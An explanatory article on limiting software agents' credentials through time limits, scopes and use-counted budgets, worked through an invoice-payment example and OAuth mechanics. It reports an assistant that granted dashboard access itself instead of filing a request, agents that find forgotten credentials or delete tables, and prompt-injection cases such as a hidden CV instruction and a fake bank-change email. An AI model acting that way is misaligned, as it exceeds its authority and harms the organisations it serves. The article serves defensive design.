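# Use-Counted Permits and Time-Limited Credentials for Software Agents

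## What an agent's credential does

A software agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, such as sending an email, querying a database or moving money, and ordinary software carries it out. The services that perform these actions do so only for authorized parties, so the agent presents a credential, which is data showing that its holder may act. Examples include a password, an API key (the string a program supplies when it calls another program's interface, or API), and the data a calendar service gives an app after the user clicks "allow".

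Whoever grants a credential can limit it. A time limit makes it expire, a scope confines it to certain operations on certain resources, and a use limit ends it after a set number of actions or amount of spending. Time limits and scopes are standard on the web. Use limits are less common and harder to build, because somebody has to track how much has been used.

For example, a finance manager may want an agent to pay 40 supplier invoices that total $12,000, the largest of which is for $900. The work should take about 20 minutes. The agent needs to use the email inbox that holds the invoices and the payment service that holds the money, but the manager would rather not give it full access to either.

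### From the request to the payment

The manager starts by typing "pay the supplier invoices that are due". This states a goal, and no service can check a payment against a goal. The service needs a structured record of the permitted operations, objects, recipients, time window and depth of delegation, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls an authorization envelope. A person or program has to write it. For the invoices, it might allow no operations except payments, and limit those to 40 payments, $12,000 in all, from the operating account to suppliers already on file.

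The issuer, the service that grants credentials, turns that record into a credential and gives it to the agent. The software around the agent's model supplies descriptions of the available tools, and the model proposes a call by producing a structured request, such as a request to pay $640 for invoice 17 to the account on file. No money has moved yet. The model only proposes the call, as Surapani and colleagues put it, and the system still has to decide whether to carry it out.

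A component called the enforcement point makes that decision before the action goes ahead. It checks that the credential is genuine and unexpired, that it covers this operation on this account and, if there is a use limit, that enough of the limit remains. If the credential passes, the payment service moves the $640 and returns a confirmation, which the agent reads before starting invoice 18.

Builders have some choice about where to put the enforcement point, and each option has a drawback. A check close to the model can use information about the task and the earlier steps, but an agent that reaches the payment service by another route bypasses it. A check inside the payment service is hard to bypass, but often the only information available there is who holds the credential. Surapani and colleagues describe six positions between these two and recommend using several in layers. An instruction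 in the agent's prompt to spend no more than $12,000 is not one of the six. Training makes models propose fewer unauthorized actions, but compliance remains probabilistic, and a prompt leaves no record of any decision.

### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) already has separate entries for the two. They are easy to confuse because, on many websites, signing in seems to do both at once.

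Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, describes a test of his team's assistant, which could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was tomorrow. Within seconds, the assistant called the endpoint that changes permissions instead of filing a request as it was supposed to. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do that. A stronger sign-in would have made no difference, because a sign-in shows who is asking, not whether the assistant may grant access.

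Vuppala suggests running one request three times before launch, with the same successful sign-in each time. The first run follows the approval path, the second has the agent attempt the grant directly, and the third uses a timeout to force a retry. Access should change only in a run that the designated approver has approved. His story is one team's anecdote, but the check takes little effort and also applies to the invoices. Even if a payment service verifies beyond doubt that the finance agent is calling, that doesn't justify paying a supplier the company has never dealt with.

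### The credential and its limits

Suppose the manager does the quickest thing and gives the agent the company's own API key for the payment service. That key works as a bearer token, a credential that anyone who has it can use in the same way as any other holder. Jones and Hardt (2012) give this definition in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (the part on bearer tokens in the web's standard for delegated access). If the key ends up in a log file, anyone who reads the log can make payments.

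*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often leave keys and tokens in plain text in configuration files, markdown files and logs, and that API keys give broad access to a service. Some credentials work only together with a cryptographic key that stays with the rightful holder, so a thief often can't use a stolen one. This does not stop the rightful holder from making a wrong payment.

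A capability is an unforgeable credential that names a resource and the operations its holder may perform on it. Anyone can write down a file's name, so the operating system must check separately whether the program using that name may open the file. An open file handle, by contrast, both identifies the file and permits reading it. The operating system creates the handle and keeps it in protected memory. A capability for the invoice run would cover payments from the operating account to suppliers on file, but would give no access to the payroll account. An unforgeable capability can still be copied, so one sent over a network as a string can also be a bearer token.

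The scope of the manager's credential is payments from one account to listed suppliers, each of $900 or less. The $900 ceiling is part of the scope because it determines which payments qualify, regardless of how many there are. The time limit, or TTL ("time to live"), is how long the service accepts the credential after issue. The sample response in Jones and Hardt sets it at 3,600 seconds. With that limit, a credential issued for a 20-minute job would keep working for 40 minutes after the last payment.

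A consumable permit is a credential whose authority runs out after a set number of uses or a set amount. Its budget is the total it allows in stated units, here 40 payments and $12,000. One credential can carry a scope, a TTL and a budget, and each stops payments that the others allow. A payment to an unlisted account in minute 5 fails on scope. A $300 payment to a listed supplier in minute 70 fails because the hour-long TTL has expired. A forty-first payment in minute 18, also $300 to a listed supplier, is within the scope and the TTL, so only the budget stops it. Ordinary OAuth scopes cannot express such a budget. Surapani and colleagues list invocation limits, permitted recipients and expiry on task completion among the things these scopes leave out.

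The ideas behind these credentials date from different decades. Capabilities come from the operating systems of the 1960s. Dennis and Van Horn (1965), in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, described how to keep computations separate on a shared machine by giving each process a list of capabilities, which name objects and the access the process has to them. OAuth was developed for the web, where an app could get someone's photos only by asking for the password to the photo site. As Hardt (2012) explains in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, this gave the app far more access than it needed, and the owner could not limit what the access covered or how long it lasted. The owner could shut out one app only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. A small ad hoc group produced OAuth 1.0, and version 2.0 followed in October 2012. In version 2.0, the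 app uses an access token (unrelated to the text tokens that a language model processes) with its own scope and lifetime. Use-limited credentials are a research idea from the 2000s, and the main example is a 2007 system of consumable credentials. NIST finds that people commonly give agents their own personal and company logins, even though OAuth was meant to end this practice.

### Why agents strain credentials made for people and fixed programs

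A conventional service account is a login for a program that runs stable code against resources chosen in advance. A reviewer can read an invoice script, for example, and work out every call it will make, whereas an agent picks its calls at run time. NIST warns that agents may try several paths to a goal, use unexpected tools or data and, even under strict limits, find forgotten credentials that widen their access. The set of available tools is also growing. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent approved to read a calendar can later gain access to email or payments without anyone deploying new code.

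Retries can cause duplicate payments. Suppose the payment for invoice 17 goes through, but the confirmation is lost in a timeout and the agent tries again. Unless the service detects the repeat, the supplier receives $1,280 in total. Parallel work can cause overspending. A coordinating agent might give ten invoices to each of four sub-agents, and if each checks the budget before the others' payments have registered, all four can count the same money as available.

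Delegation to sub-agents also loses information. The sub-agent receives only part of the coordinating agent's summary of the task, and the credential it presents may identify the software but not the manager or what she asked for. Surapani and colleagues note that a call may be proper as the first step of a task but no longer proper as the fiftieth.

Having a person approve each payment means 40 prompts for 40 invoices, and people who see too many requests stop reading them. NIST compares the result to an attack in which someone floods a user's phone with login requests until the user taps "approve" to make them stop. It would be more sensible to have the manager approve one list of 40 suppliers and amounts, and have the system restrict the agent to those payments. Her approval is then in effect a consumable permit. The agent must not be able to produce that approval itself because, as Biometric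 Update points out, the record of an approval is worthless if the agent can click its own approve button.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The invoice agent also reads text written by strangers, and some of it may steer the agent to act against its user's wishes. Such text is called prompt injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a CV with a hidden instruction for the recruiter's system to approve the candidate for interview. The invoice agent could receive an email in which an attacker claims that a supplier's bank details have changed and that the full balance must go to the new account today.

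David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 because he kept meeting security professionals who expected prompt injection to have a clean fix, as SQL injection, the older attack in his title, does. In SQL injection, the attacker types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries stop the attack by ensuring that the database never treats the form's contents as commands. Language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and data. They receive both as one run of text and predict what comes next, so prompt injection may never be eliminated in the same way. David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

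*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the source of the phrase, tells a nearly true story from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

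The compiler cannot solve this by refusing to write to any file in that directory, because some users may have a legitimate reason to write there. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added one. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's permissions, with no way to state which one a given write should use. A confused deputy is a program in that position that is led to use its own authority for someone else. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A user who has no right to write to the billing file has no capability for writing to it, and so cannot give one to the compiler.

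It is less clear whether that cure works for agents. Surapani and colleagues write that the confused deputy cannot arise where a component's only authority comes through references it holds, although they found no agent framework that enforces this from end to end. Their claim seems too strong for the invoice job. The agent properly holds both a credential for reading the inbox and a permit to pay, so the fraud requires no borrowed authority. The email only has to influence which payee the model writes into a call that the agent was going to make anyway. Hardy's compiler would have used each capability where its code specified, but a language model's choice of how to use one is affected by the text it has just read. Capabilities are still useful because they keep the payroll account out of reach.

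Limits on an agent's permissions help more when the task doesn't involve paying anyone. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks only for a summary of the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the coordinating agent passes to a finance sub-agent without the read-only restriction. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. It identifies its caller correctly but cannot detect that an email prompted the call. A sub-agent with read-only access could not have made the payment. The trade outlet Enterprise Security Tech, summarising guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes a similar danger in which compromised agents with excessive permissions approve payments while the audit logs look legitimate.

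David C relays the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, this means the model that reads the invoices should not be able to pay them. The builder would split the job between one component that extracts suppliers and amounts and another that never reads the emails and pays only accounts on file. If one component does both, he advises assuming that an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and will do the worst they allow. With the company's API key, the loss could be everything in the account, while the manager's permit limits it to $12,000, in payments of at most $900 to suppliers the company already pays.

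## Choosing a time limit, a scope or a use count

The manager's permit limits the possible loss to $12,000 because it caps the total amount paid. An expiry time or a limit on the number of payments alone would have allowed a far larger loss. The worst case is easy to calculate, and it often bears little relation to how the agent normally behaves.

### How many actions one credential permits

Let r be the highest rate at which a service accepts requests from the holder of a credential, and T the credential's time limit. The holder can carry out at most r × T actions before the credential expires. A use count of N limits the holder to N actions, at any speed. A credential with both limits permits at most the smaller of r × T and N. *AgentCap* (2026), a design for checking agents' tool calls, puts an expiry time and a call budget in the same credential.

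The r in the formula is the fastest rate the service will accept, not the agent's usual rate. This makes time limits awkward for software, because T has to be long enough for an honest run at normal speed, but the number of actions it permits depends on the fastest possible run. The invoice agent makes about one payment every 30 seconds. If the payment service accepts two a second, a credential that lasts for the 20-minute job permits 2,400 payments, 60 times as many as the job needs. A credential limited to 40 payments by time alone would have to expire after 20 seconds, before the honest agent had made its second payment.

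*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to revocation, the early cancellation of a credential. If the service accepting a credential doesn't receive notice of the cancellation, the holder can keep using it until it expires. If 60 seconds remain, a person who clicks once a second can make 60 more requests, while a program making 10,000 calls a second can make 600,000. With a use count of n, the holder can make at most n more. The holder then has to ask the issuer for a new credential, and the issuer refuses.

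Parakhin tested this in a simulation of an agent that updates sales records at 100 operations per tick (one step of simulated time). The issuer revoked the credential at the start. A 60-tick time limit allowed 6,000 operations, and a 50-use limit allowed 50. All ten runs gave identical figures because nothing in the scenario was random, so the result confirms the formulas but adds little to what we know about agents. The 120-fold gap follows from the choice of 60 ticks and 50 uses.

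A slower scenario, in which ten banking agents each had an even chance of acting on any tick, is more informative. The agents made an average of 29.9 unauthorized operations under a 120-tick time limit and 32.3 under a count of 60. At that pace, 60 uses last about 120 ticks, so the two limits had nearly the same effect. Parakhin concludes that agents running faster than about ten operations a second should not hold time-limited credentials. A better conclusion would be that they should not hold credentials with *only* a time limit, since a count without an expiry leaves any unused authority available indefinitely.

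These bounds apply to one credential. If the issuer automatically replaces each credential when it runs out, k credentials permit up to k × r × T actions under a time limit, or k × N under a count, so the total is unlimited unless something limits k. In Parakhin's scheme, the agent gets another 50 uses every time it runs out, unless someone has revoked its access. The count therefore sets how often the issuer checks for revocation, but does not cap the total number of uses. Checking more often requires more requests to the issuer. With a count of 50, 2% of operations need one, and with a count of 10, 10% do.

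The manager wants a firm limit of forty invoice payments, so someone has to make a new decision before the forty-first. Single-use credentials don't remove the need for that decision. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can do more than one approval allows by obtaining new credentials if the issuer keeps no lasting record of what it has already allowed.

### The invoice run in numbers

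The most an agent can spend depends on the number of actions it can take, the cap on one payment, c, and the total budget, B. This maximum is min(B, c × min(r × T, N)), or the account balance if that is smaller. The table applies this formula to the invoice job, where the service accepts two payments a second.

| Limits on the credential | Most payments | Most money |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 7,200 | The whole account |
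| 60 minutes, $900 per payment | 7,200 | $6.48 million |
| 40 payments | 40 | The whole account |
| 40 payments, $900 per payment | 40 | $36,000 |
| 40 payments, $900 per payment, $12,000 in total | 40 | $12,000 |

Without a cap on each payment, a single use can empty the account, so the count of 40 gives no financial protection. With the cap, 40 payments can still add up to three times the intended total, because the cap has to cover the largest invoice, which is three times the average. The total budget prevents this overspending but doesn't limit the number of payments. Someone could split $12,000 into 1.2 million payments of one cent, so it makes sense to keep the count as well.

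The last row still allows a loss of $12,000 in seven seconds, which is long enough for the 14 payments of $900 needed to use it up. Shortening the time limit from an hour to half an hour would not change that.

None of these numbers limits who receives the money. Without a list of payees, all $12,000 could go to an attacker's account in payments that satisfy every cap. The list has to be part of the scope, and the agent must not be able to edit it. If the agent can change the bank details on file, an attacker can get around the list by having it do that first. The manager's approved list of 40 suppliers and amounts is stricter because it also prevents the agent from overpaying the right supplier.

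### Theft, loops, injected instructions and stalled tasks

The limits also have different effects when something goes wrong. The four main problems a builder has to plan for are a stolen credential, an agent that repeats an action in a loop, a prompt injection that steers the agent, and a task that stops halfway.

| Limit | Stolen credential | Runaway loop | Prompt injection | Stalled task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
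| Time limit | The thief can act until it expires | The loop runs until it expires, for up to r × T actions | No protection before it expires | Ends leftover authority, but can also cut off a slow honest job |
| Scope | The thief can perform only the covered operations | Repeats of a covered action continue | Blocks anything outside the scope, such as a payment to an unlisted account | Leftover authority remains |
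| Use count | The thief gets the remaining uses, and the agent loses them | The loop ends after the remaining uses | Each remaining use can do harm | Unused uses remain |
| Total amount | The thief can spend the remainder | The loop ends when the money runs out | Limits the loss to the remainder | Unspent money remains |

A time limit helps most against a thief who finds the credential long after it was issued. An API key left in a log is still dangerous a year later, while an hour-long credential has usually expired by the time anyone reads the log. A time limit does very little against a thief who acts at once, as a program can. With a use-counted permit, the real agent is refused once the thief has made all 40 permitted payments, and that refusal may be the first sign that anything is wrong.

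Loops are an ordinary fault and can happen without an attacker. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. A limit on the count or the total is the natural remedy, since each call in a loop is often permitted on its own. Of these limits, only scope can stop the first harmful payment in a prompt injection attack, while the others only limit how many more follow.

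A use count also needs an expiry time in case a task stalls. Suppose the agent pays 25 invoices, then has to wait overnight for the manager to answer a question. The remaining 15 payments stay available that night, and into the next week if nobody remembers them. An expiry time removes them. But Surapani and colleagues note that expiry doesn't follow the task. A credential can outlast the task, or it can expire partway through and force a new approval with no record of why the agent needed it. If credentials often expire mid-task, people start granting broad "remember my approval" permissions, which brings back the problem that short credentials were meant to solve.

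Once the invoice permit limits the count and the total, the formula gives a maximum loss of $12,000 even with a longer time limit. The manager can therefore allow an hour, or an afternoon, and have the system cancel the permit when the last invoice goes through. With a time limit alone, every extra minute would allow another 120 payments.

### Budgets and rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of actions in a period, such as two payments a minute, and refills when the next period begins, whereas a budget does not refill. They are easy to confuse because both count actions and the same software often enforces both. An agent limited to two payments a minute can still make 20,160 payments in a week, worth $18.1 million at $900 each.

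A rate limit is useful alongside an expiry time because it sets r. Without one, r is whatever the payment service can handle. At two payments a minute, the hour-long credential permits 120 payments and $108,000, compared with 7,200 payments and $6.48 million at two a second. The slower rate also gives people time to react, since spending the $12,000 now takes about seven minutes. Parakhin adds that a rate limiter slows an agent whose access the issuer has revoked but never sends it back to the issuer, so the agent keeps using a credential it should no longer have.

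Monthly spending limits fall between time limits and use counts. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that checks requests from a company's staff and software before they reach language models. The gateway combines spending limits over a set period, per-minute rate limits that protect shared quotas, and budgets for individual workflows. It blocks a request once any of these runs out. A monthly limit stops gradual overspending, but an agent can spend the full amount on the last evening of one month and again the next morning. The workflow budget is the right model for the invoice run because it ends with the job.

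### What to count

The simplest unit to count is the call, which almost any enforcement point can track. This works when every call does roughly the same amount, such as paying one invoice. But one call to an email service may reach 5,000 people, and one database command may delete a million rows. A limit of ten calls gives almost no protection in these cases. It is better to count recipients for email and rows for deletions.

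For read access, a limit on records or bytes makes it harder to copy a whole customer database in one request. The limit has to be right from the start because, as Parakhin points out, an agent that has read 50 records still has their contents after it loses access.

The enforcement point must also be able to measure the unit, preferably before the action. This is easy for payments, where the request includes the amount, but harder for calls to a language model, where the price depends on the length of an answer that hasn't been generated yet. *Token Budgets* deals with this by setting aside an upper estimate of the cost before each call and refusing any call that would exceed the cap. The cap holds only if the estimate is an upper bound and the provider doesn't raise its prices during the session.

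*Concordat* (2026), a software library for structuring the work of agents, shows what can go wrong when a limit uses a unit that the enforcing software cannot measure. It limits text tokens, tool calls and dollars together, and a run stops when any of these budgets runs out. The library counts tokens and calls, but it has no record of the models' prices, so the application has to report the dollars spent. If the application doesn't report them, there is no dollar limit. Version 0.0.3 also ignored a dollar budget that had run out, which version 0.0.4 fixed.

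Other units measure the computer's workload. *Agent libOS* (2026), a software layer that manages agents somewhat as an operating system manages programs, counts bytes read and written, processor time and peak memory, among other things. These units are good for catching runaway programs, but they can't distinguish a good payment from a bad one, because both take the same processor time. *Agent libOS* uses a separate check to decide whether work is permitted, and its budgets limit how much permitted work may run.

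When no single unit covers the risk, a permit can use several, as the manager's does by limiting both the number of payments and the total dollars. Separate budgets for different kinds of action also let other work continue when one budget runs out. In the company gateway, a user who exhausts the budget for the most expensive models can still use other models. An office assistant could have one limit for emails and another for calendar changes.

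### Charging for estimated risk

When an agent issues refunds, writes to customers and edits a database, its actions have no obvious common unit. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), a proposal published in May, uses estimated risk as the unit. The idea comes from insurance, where a company sets money aside for claims it may have to pay. Each risky action has a toll, an estimate of the loss it might cause, and the agent can keep acting as long as the tolls add up to no more than a fixed budget.

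The model in this scheme never holds a credential for the database or the payment service. When it proposes an action, other software quotes a toll, which is an estimate of how much more loss the action could cause than a safe substitute would, plus a margin for error. The substitute for a large refund is a draft that a person can approve, and the substitute for a deletion is a log entry recording what the agent proposed to delete. Reading data, adding records and making small payments carry no toll.

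If the toll fits the remaining budget, the software deducts it and issues a signed credential for that one action. Otherwise, the software carries out the substitute or passes the request to a person. The credential has an expiry time and a maximum toll, which is why Chen calls it toll-bounded. The component that performs the action checks the credential again before proceeding. If the relevant data have changed since the quote, or the toll would now exceed the maximum, the credential no longer works for that action and the agent needs a new quote.

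The toll is not refunded even if the action turns out to be harmless. In return, Chen offers a guarantee that total losses will stay within total tolls with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For a 95% guarantee, the tolls must be large enough that the chances of each action's loss exceeding its toll add up to no more than 5% over the whole run. Spread evenly over 40 actions, that allows each toll a 0.125% chance, or 1 in 800, of being too low. It seems doubtful that many companies have enough records of their agents' mistakes to estimate losses that rare. Chen leaves it to later work to test, on fresh data, whether the tolls are large enough.

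Chen's own stress tests show how a poor estimate undermines the budget. In one, the budget was 500 and a single $500 refund carried a toll of 675, so the software refused it. Ten $50 coupons, worth the same in total, went through without any toll because each was small enough to count as low-risk. The revised scheme adds up what one customer receives over a period and sets the toll at 1.5 times the amount above $50. The refund and the ten coupons then each have a toll of 1.5 × 450 = 675. If the software deducted the toll one coupon at a time, seven coupons would still go through before the budget ran out, so Chen has it calculate the toll for the whole bundle before issuing any coupons.

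In another test, a command to delete a table came through a general-purpose database tool. The software assigned it the toll for an ordinary external action, 230, instead of the 1,000 for a deletion, and the table was deleted. The fix was to have the software read the command itself and set the toll according to what the command would do.

A correct toll can also allow a destructive action if the budget is large enough. Chen replayed 360 recorded runs of agents working on a database at various budgets. At budgets up to 6,250, no run included a destructive action. At 6,500, which covers the toll for deleting a table, 53% of runs did, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. In a separate live trial, a budget of 500 prevented every loss, but this is weak evidence for the pricing because 500 was too little for any of the risky actions available.

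Surapani and colleagues argue that a risk score must not replace fixed checks for things that should never happen, and the database results support them. If the agent should never delete tables, the simplest protection is a scope that excludes deletion. Risk estimates are more useful for deciding which permitted actions need a person's approval. They add little for the invoices, because the amount at stake is already in dollars.

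### How many uses to allow

Someone can usually work out beforehand how many payments, outgoing emails or deletions a task needs. The manager can count her invoices, a mailing has a list of recipients, and a database can count the rows that match a condition before it deletes any. The limit can equal that number, as long as a failed attempt doesn't count as a use. Any spare uses added in case of trouble are also available to an attacker or an agent stuck in a loop. If a forty-first invoice turns up, asking the manager about it takes her a minute.

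A limit that suits one job may be useless for another. In Chen's tests, the budget needed to release half of the agents' risk-weighted authority ranged from 289 units in a customer refund simulation to 6,457 in the database runs, a 22-fold difference. The refund simulation had only five scenarios, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much, but the size of the gap is a good reason not to copy a default from someone else's system.

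Limits are harder to set for searching and coding, because nobody knows at the start how many steps the work will take. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes an agent that judges proposed factory rules by looking through linked records. In two worked examples, it needed nine calls to judge one rule and six to judge another, including a final call to give its answer. A limit of eight would have allowed all of the research on the first rule but stopped the agent before it could answer.

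An honest agent won't necessarily make more calls when given a higher limit. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a search agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of 13.8 searches with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100. But averages can hide wide variation between questions. *DeepStress* (2026) finds that some models use a similar number of calls for each question and soon stop improving as the limit rises, while others vary widely and improve more gradually. A limit chosen for the first kind of model would cut off legitimate work by the second. Software that helps an agent ration its calls can reduce this problem, although *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) describes the benefit as "useful but not uniform".

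The cost of coding work varies similarly. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports the cost of running Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, with GPT-5.4 on 80 command-line tasks at each of three effort settings. Only four of the 240 runs cost more than $5, and the most expensive cost $12.66. No run cost more than $2.66 with a different agent program using the same model on the same tasks. The right spending cap therefore depends on the agent program as well as the task. For Codex CLI on these tasks, a $15 cap would not have interrupted any of the runs but would still have stopped a runaway loop.

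These caps mainly limit the owner's bill. They don't prevent all serious mistakes, since a coding agent can delete the wrong directory for a few cents. For open-ended work, it therefore seems best to set a loose limit on steps or spending and tight counts on the few actions that affect other people, such as publishing a release or emailing a customer. An agent could then be allowed 200 searches but only one release.

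## Issuing time-limited and scoped access

An OAuth 2.0 access token can have both a time limit and a scope, so builders don't have to invent a way to issue them. OAuth doesn't count how often an agent uses the token, although the authorization code that the agent exchanges for it works only once.

### How an agent gets a token

In the invoice job, the manager is the person granting access, the agent's software is the client, and the payment service accepts the tokens. An authorization server issues them. Hardt sets out the usual sequence:

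1. The agent's software sends the manager's browser to the authorization server, with the software's registered identifier and the scope it wants, such as "payments:write".
2. The authorization server signs the manager in and asks whether she agrees. She enters her password there, so the agent never sees it.
3. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the agent's software with an authorization code.
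4. The agent's software sends the code directly to the authorization server and, if it has a secret of its own, proves its identity.
5. The server checks the code and returns an access token, normally with its lifetime in seconds. It may add a refresh token, which the software can use to get more access tokens.
6. The agent's software sends the access token with each payment request, and the payment service checks it.

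Issuing a code first and exchanging it for an access token keeps the token out of the browser, where other software might read it. The code does pass through the browser, so it must expire quickly (Hardt recommends ten minutes at most) and work only once. If someone presents it again, the server must refuse and should cancel any tokens it has issued for that code, because one of the two presenters may have stolen it.

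The code is therefore a single-use permit. To enforce that limit, the authorization server has to remember which codes it has accepted. This is fairly easy because the same server issues and redeems them all.

The manager approves a scope once and doesn't see the individual payments. An agent that runs on a schedule may skip her approval altogether. Under OAuth's client credentials grant, the software proves its own identity and receives a token based on access that someone arranged earlier, so nobody is present to notice an odd request.

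### Checking expiry takes only a clock

An access token can be a random string that the issuer looks up in its records, or it can contain its own details and a signature. The usual signed format is the JSON Web Token (JWT), which can include the scope, the expiry time and the audience, meaning the service that should accept it. The issuer signs these details with a private key, and the service checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing the expiry time invalidates the signature.

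The main practical advantage of time limits is that each machine can enforce them on its own, which probably explains much of why they are so common. Suppose a payment service runs on 50 machines. Each can check a token's signature and compare the expiry time with its own clock, without contacting the issuer or the other 49. A limit of 40 payments can't work this way. The signed token would still state "40" after the fortieth payment, and a machine that had handled three of those payments would have no record of the other 37. To enforce the limit, the machines would need a shared ledger that they update with every payment.

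A machine whose clock is two minutes slow accepts tokens for two minutes after they expire. This hardly matters for an hour-long token, but it adds 40% to the life of a five-minute one.

### How five minutes becomes a day

Refresh tokens let an agent use short-lived access tokens without the manager having to approve a new one every five minutes. When an access token expires, the agent's software sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token. The new token lasts another five minutes and can't have a broader scope than the manager originally approved.

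An agent that keeps refreshing its five-minute access token for 24 hours uses 288 tokens and has access all day. At two payments a second, it could make 172,800 payments. The five-minute limit still helps if someone steals only an access token, but it doesn't end the agent's own access, and a thief who gets a usable refresh token can also continue all day.

Hardt lets the authorization server decide whether to issue a refresh token. For a 20-minute invoice run, the simplest choice is one 30-minute access token and no refresh token. A longer job needs a fixed end time for the whole grant, configured separately from the access token's lifetime. After that time, the authorization server refuses to refresh the access token.

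Many issuers replace the refresh token each time the software uses it, a practice called rotation. If a thief and the real agent both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a token that the server has already replaced, which reveals the theft. Rotation can also cause false alarms when, for example, four sub-agents share one refresh token. After the first uses it, the other three still hold the replaced token, and presenting it looks like theft. It is safer to have one component refresh the token for all of them.

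### Broad scopes and detailed requests

An OAuth scope is a list of short strings whose meanings each authorization server defines. The string "payments:write" might let the agent pay anyone any amount. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a 2023 standard (RFC 9396) by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, lets the client send a structured request instead. In its main example, the client asks to pay €123.50 to "Merchant A" at a stated account. The authorization server shows the user these details, then works with the payment service to enforce what she approves.

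For the invoices, the agent's software could send 40 entries, each with a supplier, an account and an amount. If the account numbers come from the supplier file and not from emails, a later prompt injection can't redirect a payment, because the new account would not match the token. The request normally travels through the browser, where someone could alter it, so Lodderstedt and colleagues advise clients to sign it or send it directly to the authorization server when its integrity matters.

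Separate entries matter because when one entry lists several values in the standard's common fields, the permission covers every combination of them. A request to "read" and "write" both "contacts" and "photos" covers all four pairings, so software that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two entries. If a payment service applied the same rule to suppliers and amounts, the agent could pay any listed amount to any listed supplier.

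Neither "payments:write" nor the detailed request specifies how many times the agent may pay. The standard's common fields cover the service's location, the actions, the types of data, a particular resource and the level of privilege, but not a use count. In the €123.50 example, the authorization server returns a one-hour access token and a refresh token. If the payment service only compared each request with the token, an agent could make the same payment 7,200 times in that hour, totaling €889,200. A bank would presumably treat the approval as covering one payment, but it would need its own rule and records to do so.

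A service can define an extra field for the maximum number of payments. The agent's software can't add this field on its own, because the authorization server must reject a request with fields it doesn't recognise. Rejecting the request is better than silently ignoring the field, which would leave the manager believing in a limit that nobody enforces. Even when the server recognises the field, the payment service needs a ledger to enforce the limit.

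Detailed requests are also harder for an agent to use with an unfamiliar service, since each service defines its own request types. Zehavi (2026) notes in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that the standard has no metadata describing these types, so clients depend on arrangements made in advance. The draft proposes a way for clients to look up the descriptions. Until something like it is in use, an agent that finds a new tool at run time may have to request a broad scope instead.

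### Cancelling a token early

If the manager sees something wrong after ten payments, she can have the authorization server revoke the agent's access. RFC 7009 defines a standard way for software to request this. The server updates its own records at once, but the change may not reach the payment service.

A payment service that checks signed tokens offline can easily verify expiry without contacting the issuer. But it also won't learn that a token has been revoked, so it will keep accepting the token until it expires.

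The alternative is introspection under RFC 7662, in which the payment service sends the token to the authorization server, which replies whether it is active. The reply can also include the approved payee and amount, as Lodderstedt and colleagues show. Introspection requires an extra request for each payment, and the payment service needs a rule for handling payments when the authorization server is down. Services can reduce the traffic by reusing a reply for a short time, but revocation then takes longer to take effect.

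| How the payment service checks | Longest delay after revocation | Payments possible in that time, at two a second |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, one-hour token | 60 minutes | 7,200 |
| Offline, five-minute token | 5 minutes | 600 |
| Introspection, with answers kept for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 |
| Introspection for every request | Almost none | Those already in progress |

These figures hold only if the authorization server also stops accepting the refresh token. If the manager's tools cancel only the access token, the agent's software may use the refresh token to get another.

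The invoice agent makes payments infrequently, so introspecting the token before each one would add very little traffic. Offline checks make more sense for frequent, low-risk requests such as reading a product list. Introspection checks only the token, so it would still return "active" if a supplier had withdrawn the invoice after the manager approved it.

### Making a stolen token useless

As Hardt acknowledges, OAuth 2.0 alone does not let the payment service check that the software presenting a token is the software that received it. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449) adds this check. The agent's software creates a key pair and keeps the private key, and the authorization server ties the access token to the public key. Credentials that work only with the holder's key are called sender-constrained.

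For each request, the software signs a short proof that includes the request's type and destination address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the access token. The payment service checks the proof against the public key tied to the token. Someone who finds the token in a log can't produce a valid proof.

A thief who copies both the token and a recent proof might still reuse them at the same address. The service can prevent this by accepting only fresh proofs, recording their identifiers and rejecting repeats. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which usually contains a payment's amount and payee, so DPoP doesn't protect those details from alteration.

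If the private key is stored in the same configuration file as the token, a thief can take both. Keeping the key in a separate signing component or a hardware key store is safer, although an attacker who controls the agent may still be able to get signatures from it.

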